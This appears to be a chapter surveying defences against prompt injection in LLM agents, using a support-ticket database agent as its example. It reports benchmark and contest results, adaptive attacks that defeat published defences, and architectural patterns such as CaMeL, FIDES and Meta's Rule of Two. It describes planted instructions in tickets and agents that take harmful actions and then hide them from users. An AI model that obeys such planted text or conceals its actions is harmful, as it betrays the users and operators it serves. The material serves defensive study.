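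Differential privacy limits what a questioner can learn from the answers, but the company that hosts the documents and the model can still read everything. Lahjouji and Colaco describe techniques that guard against the host instead. Private information retrieval lets a client fetch an item from a server without revealing which one. Downloading the whole database would achieve this, but practical schemes use cryptography or several servers that don't cooperate. Trusted execution runs the search and the model in a sealed part of the processor, called an enclave, that is designed to keep the machine's operator from reading the data inside. Neither technique limits what the questioner can learn from the answers. If the support company moved its assistant into an enclave, its hosting supplier could no longer read the tickets, but a customer could still try the same extraction queries.

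## Tests of defences against planted instructions

An enclave hides the support company's tickets from its supplier, but the agent still reads them, including any ticket with a planted instruction to email out the customer list. Experts disagree about how to deal with such instructions. Companies that build language models mostly try to make the model resist them through training, filters and monitoring. Others, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, say a model can't reliably separate instructions from data, so the surrounding system has to limit what the model can do if it follows a planted instruction.

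### Hardening the model or limiting the damage

The best argument for hardening models is that failure rates have fallen fast. In OpenAI's own tests of August 2026, instructions hidden in outside content succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77 per cent of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a rate of 0.21 per cent for its successor. A hardened model also stays useful, because it can still read a ticket and decide what to do next. Developers can add further layers of defence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Real attackers usually know less about their target than testers do, and every failed attempt may expose them.

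The opposing argument starts from how models work. David C argues that the underlying technology does not distinguish instructions from data, and that training and filters add this distinction on top. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) compare the problem with that of image classifiers, which attackers can still fool after more than a decade of research. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model. Attackers also look for one attack that works and reuse it, rather than sending average ones. Anthropic itself points out that a single email can go to a thousand inboxes.

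In practice the positions overlap. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* describes Lockdown Mode, announced in February 2026, which limits or disables risky features such as web browsing. David C recommends marking outside text as data because it makes attacks harder. The disagreement is mainly over what an operator may assume when deciding which powers to give an agent. A failure rate of one in a thousand may be tolerable if successful attacks turn up at random, but it is a poor measure of the danger if an attacker can search for them.

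### AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, simulates accounts an assistant might use, such as email, online banking and travel booking. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests. Each security test pairs a task with an attacker's goal and places the attacker's instructions in content the agent has to read. Software checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

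Both checks are necessary, as Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), in *CommandSans*, show with GPT-4o:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | 46.9% | 34.7% |
| Detector that stops the agent | 7.2% | 7.8% | 0% |
| CommandSans, stronger version | 77.3% | 63.8% | 3.5% |

The detector stopped every attack, but the agent completed only seven of the 97 ordinary tasks. CommandSans is a small classifier that marks the tokens that form part of an instruction to an AI system, and software deletes them before the model reads the text. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, it reduced the attack success rate from 5.0 to 0.7 per cent, and the agent completed 82 ordinary tasks instead of 86. The filter's training data contained little material about tables, so in a separate benchmark it helped less with questions about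 them, which matters for text-to-SQL.

These figures measure how well a filter handles one well-known style of attack and how much it interferes with normal use. An attacker who knows about the filter would write a different kind of attack.

### Public contests

Contests let people invent new attacks. In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran one with government institutes and several model developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user an answer that didn't reveal it.

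All 13 models were vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that called tools (4.8 per cent), the group closest to a database agent, than against coding agents (2.5 per cent). Of the 27 attack strategies, text imitating the model's own reasoning had the highest success rate, which fits what Ye and colleagues found. One attack template, with minor changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

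Dziemian and colleagues call their attack success rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. The rates may be too low for a skilled attacker, since they include beginners' failures and trial runs. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded once in 200 attempts on average, but participants found a successful attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. When the researchers reran attacks that had worked on a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked on the same model again. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

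The contest has continued, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week bug bounty for attacks on agents in the form companies deploy them, which would test the product's safeguards together with the model.

### Developers' figures for 2026 models

Gray Swan turned the contest attacks into a benchmark, and Anthropic and OpenAI published results in September 2026. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios.

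| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

The two companies' figures are not directly comparable, because the attacks and the safeguards differed. Anthropic also left out models that participants had targeted in the contests, since attacks are often tailored to the models they target. Fable 5.1 therefore had the advantage of facing attacks written for other models. In 23 per cent of its runs, a safety classifier passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but this made almost no difference to the success rate.

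None of the benchmark's attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts in the tool-use scenarios, an impressive result for an agent that only calls tools. Most of the successful attacks were against agents operating a screen. A company that read only the tool-use result might conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

Anthropic's second test had different results. It used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models and then had 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models.

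| Model, with reasoning | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Attempts that succeeded, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

The probes helped a great deal, but the attacker still broke Fable 5.1 in 45 per cent of the scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 2.05 per cent chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed in 98 per cent of scenarios. The actual figure is much lower because the successes are concentrated in certain scenarios. An operator can't tell from the average whether its own agent's situation is more like the scenarios that were easy to break or the ones that were hard. The newest and most capable of the three models was also the easiest to break,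 so a company can't count on an upgrade to make its agent safer.

Anthropic describes these conditions as deliberately permissive. Someone who submits a support ticket can't practise on the company's agent, and 200 malicious tickets would attract attention.

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and also uses it in internal tests. The 0.21 per cent success rate may therefore overstate how well GPT-6 Astra resists other attackers. If each attempt succeeded independently at that average rate, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in about 3 per cent of cases. On Gray Swan's benchmark, which uses attacks supplied by people, the figure was 8.5 per cent. TechRepublic says OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in a live product.

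### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried this in October 2025 on twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some guard against planted instructions and others against users who try to obtain forbidden material. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, exceeded 90 per cent success against most of them. These are some of the results for planted instructions:

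| Type of defence | Example | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking which text is data | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| Repeating the user's request after the data | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Comparing the agent's actions in two runs | MELON | 95% |

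The same defences can appear strong against a fixed list of attacks. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time against Meta SecAlign and as little as 1 per cent of the time against the two prompting defences. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked and 95 per cent when the attacker did, so keeping a defence secret helps a little. On a selected set of tests, an automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

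These results don't give the failure rate of a company's agent today. The models date from 2025 or earlier, the attackers had large computing budgets, and those attacking detectors could see the detectors' confidence scores, which a stranger using a web form can't. David C expects that attackers will have to refine their attempts on a live system, and recommends logging failed tool calls as an early warning. Nasr and colleagues regard detectors as useful against unsophisticated attackers, but their study seriously weakens any claim of security based on tests against a fixed list of attacks.

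All twelve defences depend on a model behaving as intended when it reads hostile text. System designs instead restrict what can happen if it doesn't.

### Patterns for a database agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their designs on one rule: once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six patterns. Applied to the support database, these look as follows:

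| Pattern | Example | What a hostile ticket can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from prepared queries and never sees the results | The text on the employee's screen |
| Plan, then execute | Before reading any tickets, the model decides to fetch them, summarise them and send the summary to the head of support | The wording of the summary |
| Map and reduce | A separate model call reads each ticket and says whether it concerns refunds, and software counts the answers | Its own yes or no |
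| Two models | A model without tools extracts an order number, and a model with tools passes it on without seeing it | The order number |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program, which software then runs on the tickets | The data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's question before the model words the answer | Anything in the answer, because this pattern guards against hostile users |

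For a text-to-SQL agent, they recommend that no model reads the rows. Suppose an employee wants a chart of refund requests by month:

1. The model receives the question and the schema, and writes a SQL query and a short Python program to draw the chart.
2. The database runs the query.
3. The Python program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the connections it needs, and draws the chart.
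4. The employee sees the chart. The rows never enter a prompt.

A command hidden in a ticket can't influence the model, because the model never receives it. This holds however persuasive the command is and however well the developer trained the model, provided that the schema contains no planted comments and the employee hasn't pasted hostile text into the question. Some databases quote the offending value when a conversion fails, so an agent that reads full error messages could still receive part of a ticket. Returning only an error code prevents this.

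Under this design, the agent can no longer check whether a result answers the question. OpenAI's internal agent looks for a faulty join when a query returns nothing, but here the model doesn't see query results. It also can't say what customers have been complaining about, because it can't read the complaints. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this limitation but don't measure how many tasks it affects.

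### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, lets a model read the tickets but keeps that model away from the tools. When the head of support asks for a summary of this week's complaints by email, one model sees only the request and writes a program like this:

```
tickets = run_sql("SELECT body FROM tickets
                   WHERE opened_on >= '2026-11-30'")
summary = read_without_tools("Summarise the complaints", tickets)
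send_email(to = current_user, body = summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. The second line calls another model that can read text but can't use tools. If a ticket includes an instruction to fetch all customers' email addresses, the system doesn't fetch them, because the program has no such query and the model can't add one.

A program fixed in advance can still leak private data. Suppose the employee asks the agent to answer a ticket using the customer's account details. A hostile ticket could give a false customer number and make the program fetch someone else's record. The interpreter therefore labels each value with its source and who may receive it. Before sending the reply, it checks these labels against the company's rules and blocks the reply if it contains another customer's details.

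Planted text can't add steps to the program or send data where the rules forbid it, as long as the interpreter works correctly, the rules cover the case and the original request is trustworthy. Planted text in a ticket can still make the summary misleading.

According to Das and colleagues, CaMeL completed between 67 and 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks securely. Its developers compare the higher figure with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. The losses are greatest on tasks whose next step depends on something in the data. For example, "Do what this customer asks" is a normal request in a support department, but the instructions then come from the customer's message, which CaMeL treats as untrusted.

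### FIDES and information-flow control

FIDES, a 2025 design from Microsoft, applies information-flow control to an agent that still decides its steps one at a time. Each piece of data carries two labels, one for who may read it and one for whether it comes from a trusted source. When the agent combines data x and y into a result z, software works out the new labels:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

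trusted(z) = trusted(x) and trusted(y)

Only people allowed to read both inputs may read the result, and one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. In the support database:

1. The agent fetches the week's tickets. The software labels them untrusted and stores them in a variable, so the planning model sees the variable's name but not the text.
2. If the planning model needs a fact from a ticket, a separate model without tools can extract it in a restricted form, such as yes or no.
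3. If the planning model reads the full text, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels. It might refuse any update that results from untrusted text, and any message to someone outside the set of permitted readers.

The readers label blocks a theft that a list of approved recipients would allow. The attacker is the customer who opened the hostile ticket, so he is an approved recipient of the reply. But the label doesn't include him as a permitted reader of other customers' email addresses, so the software won't send them to him.

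Das and colleagues report that FIDES stops some types of attack completely. The guarantee covers whatever the company's rules forbid, as long as the labels are correct. Staab and colleagues doubt that anyone can write rules for every situation in which private information might be shared. A company can label the email column once, but a customer's remark about her hospital stay may appear in any ticket. A general label on tickets would let sales staff read it. How many tasks the agent can still complete depends on how strict the rules are. If reading one ticket disables every tool that changes a record, the agent can't update the address of a customer who writes in to say she has moved.

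### Data flow control inside the database

Summers and colleagues propose enforcing such rules in the database, so that they apply to every agent that uses it. In their design for planted instructions, each table has an extra column that records whether somebody or some program has checked the row. New tickets start as unchecked. When an agent asks for ticket texts, the software rewrites its query so that the database leaves out unchecked rows:

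```sql
SELECT subject, body
FROM tickets
WHERE sanitized;
```

The model can write any query, which the pattern of choosing from prepared queries doesn't allow. Unlike access control, the software also follows rows through joins and totals. An access rule depends on who is asking and which table they want, while a data flow rule can depend on which rows contributed to each line of the result. For example, a company could require every figure it publishes to combine data from at least three people. That rule would suppress the islander's tax in a table by region, but it wouldn't stop a differencing attack.

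The rule against unchecked text is stricter than it needs to be. A count of November's tickets contains no ticket text and can't carry a command, but if one of the tickets is unchecked, the rule removes the count:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM tickets
WHERE opened_on >= '2026-11-01'
  AND opened_on <  '2026-12-01'
HAVING bool_and(sanitized);
```

An outsider could therefore submit a ticket that disrupts the company's statistics until someone checks it. A company would probably want an exception for counts.

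This design guarantees that unchecked rows don't reach the agent through the rewritten queries. Whether checked rows are harmless depends on the check, for which Summers and colleagues suggest approval by a user or a search for suspicious patterns. A pattern search has the weaknesses of other filters, and if a person has to read every ticket first, the agent saves the company little work. In early tests with a simple rule, most queries took about as long as they did without it. The agent might complete fewer tasks, depending on how many of the rows it needs are still unchecked.

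### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta published a simpler guideline, the Agents Rule of Two. Until developers can reliably detect planted instructions, an agent should have no more than two of these abilities in one session:

- processing untrusted content
- access to sensitive systems or private data
- changing data or communicating with the outside

If a task needs all three abilities, a person or another reliable check should approve the agent's actions. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but it also covers agents that change data. The support agent has all three abilities. Removing the reply tool and write access would satisfy the rule, as would hiding customer records from the agent whenever it reads tickets.

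The rule is easy to apply because it needs no special software, but two abilities can be enough to do harm. For example, an agent that can read and close strangers' tickets, but has no access to private data, could close every complaint on a stranger's instructions. Splitting the work into sessions helps only if nothing untrusted passes between them. If one session saves a summary of the tickets and the next session, which has access to customer records, reads it, the summary may include a stranger's command.

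Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that human reviewers approve unsafe actions when they are tired or overloaded. They also warn that asking for approval at every step of a database agent's work isn't practical, because the number of requests grows with every question and query.

### What the database can enforce

Ordinary database controls existed long before language models, and they work no matter what the model has read. Each one blocks a specific kind of harm:

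| Control | What it stops | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Per-user connection | Reading data that the current user may not see | Misuse of data that the user may see |
| Read-only role | Changing or deleting records | Theft and false answers |
| Row-level rules | Reading other people's rows in a shared table | Misuse of permitted rows |
| Query parsing | Forbidden commands, tables and columns | Harmful use of a permitted query |
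| Cost caps | Very slow queries and very large results | Many small queries, unless the cap covers the whole task |

Each user connects to the database separately instead of through a shared service account, and the read-only role should be set on the database login, not just in the connector. The administrator also has to restrict functions, because in some databases a query that looks like a plain SELECT can call a function that changes data or contacts another server.

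Row-level rules filter a table before the query sees it. If a table called `logins` links each login to a customer, a Postgres administrator can write:

```sql
ALTER TABLE tickets ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_tickets ON tickets
FOR SELECT
USING (customer_id =
       (SELECT customer_id FROM logins
        WHERE login = current_user));
```

A database rule can limit each customer to her own rows, so if her agent asks for all tickets, it gets only hers. Many applications don't give every customer a database login, and instead store the customer number in a session variable that the rule reads. This is safe when programmers write all the SQL, but not when a text-to-SQL agent does, because in Postgres the model's query can change the variable. The application then has to block those changes with a query parser or give each customer a separate database login.

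A query parser breaks the SQL into its parts before the database runs it. Software can then reject everything except a single SELECT on approved tables. This check is more reliable than searching the text for dangerous words, which may also appear in a harmless value. A parser can miss data behind a view, a stored query that looks like a table, so the approved list has to account for views.

Query limits can cap the number of rows returned as well as the running time. A row limit slows data theft, but an agent can still fetch a long list over several queries.

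All five controls would still allow the original attack if the head of support, who may read email addresses, asked for the summary. Least privilege would prevent this by denying the summarising agent access to the email column. David C quotes a stricter rule, under which a model that processes someone's text has only that person's privileges. After reading a stranger's ticket, the agent could then only open another ticket, because that is all the stranger can do.

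### False facts that the agent may read

These designs control what planted text can make an agent do, but they don't check whether the text is true. A competitor could submit 200 invented complaints about the company's mobile app without including a command. An agent that never reads rows will chart them as 200 complaints. CaMeL will run exactly the program the model wrote, and its summary will describe a serious problem with the app. CommandSans will delete nothing, because the complaints contain no instructions to an AI system.

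A false help article about refunds can also get past these defences. Database permissions let the agent read it because answering refund questions is the agent's job. Data flow control lets the agent return it if a reviewer has checked it for hidden commands and found none. Even the strictest plan doesn't help, because the correct plan is to look up the article and report its contents.

Labels come closest to a remedy. If FIDES marks the article as untrusted, the company can forbid the agent to grant or refuse a refund because of it, or show the employee where the answer came from. Labels that also record authority would address trust bias. But a label records where a statement came from, so it won't catch an error in an approved source. If someone in finance types a multiplier of 1.5 instead of 1.05, the agent will read an authentic rule, follow it as intended and report revenue 43 per cent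 too high.
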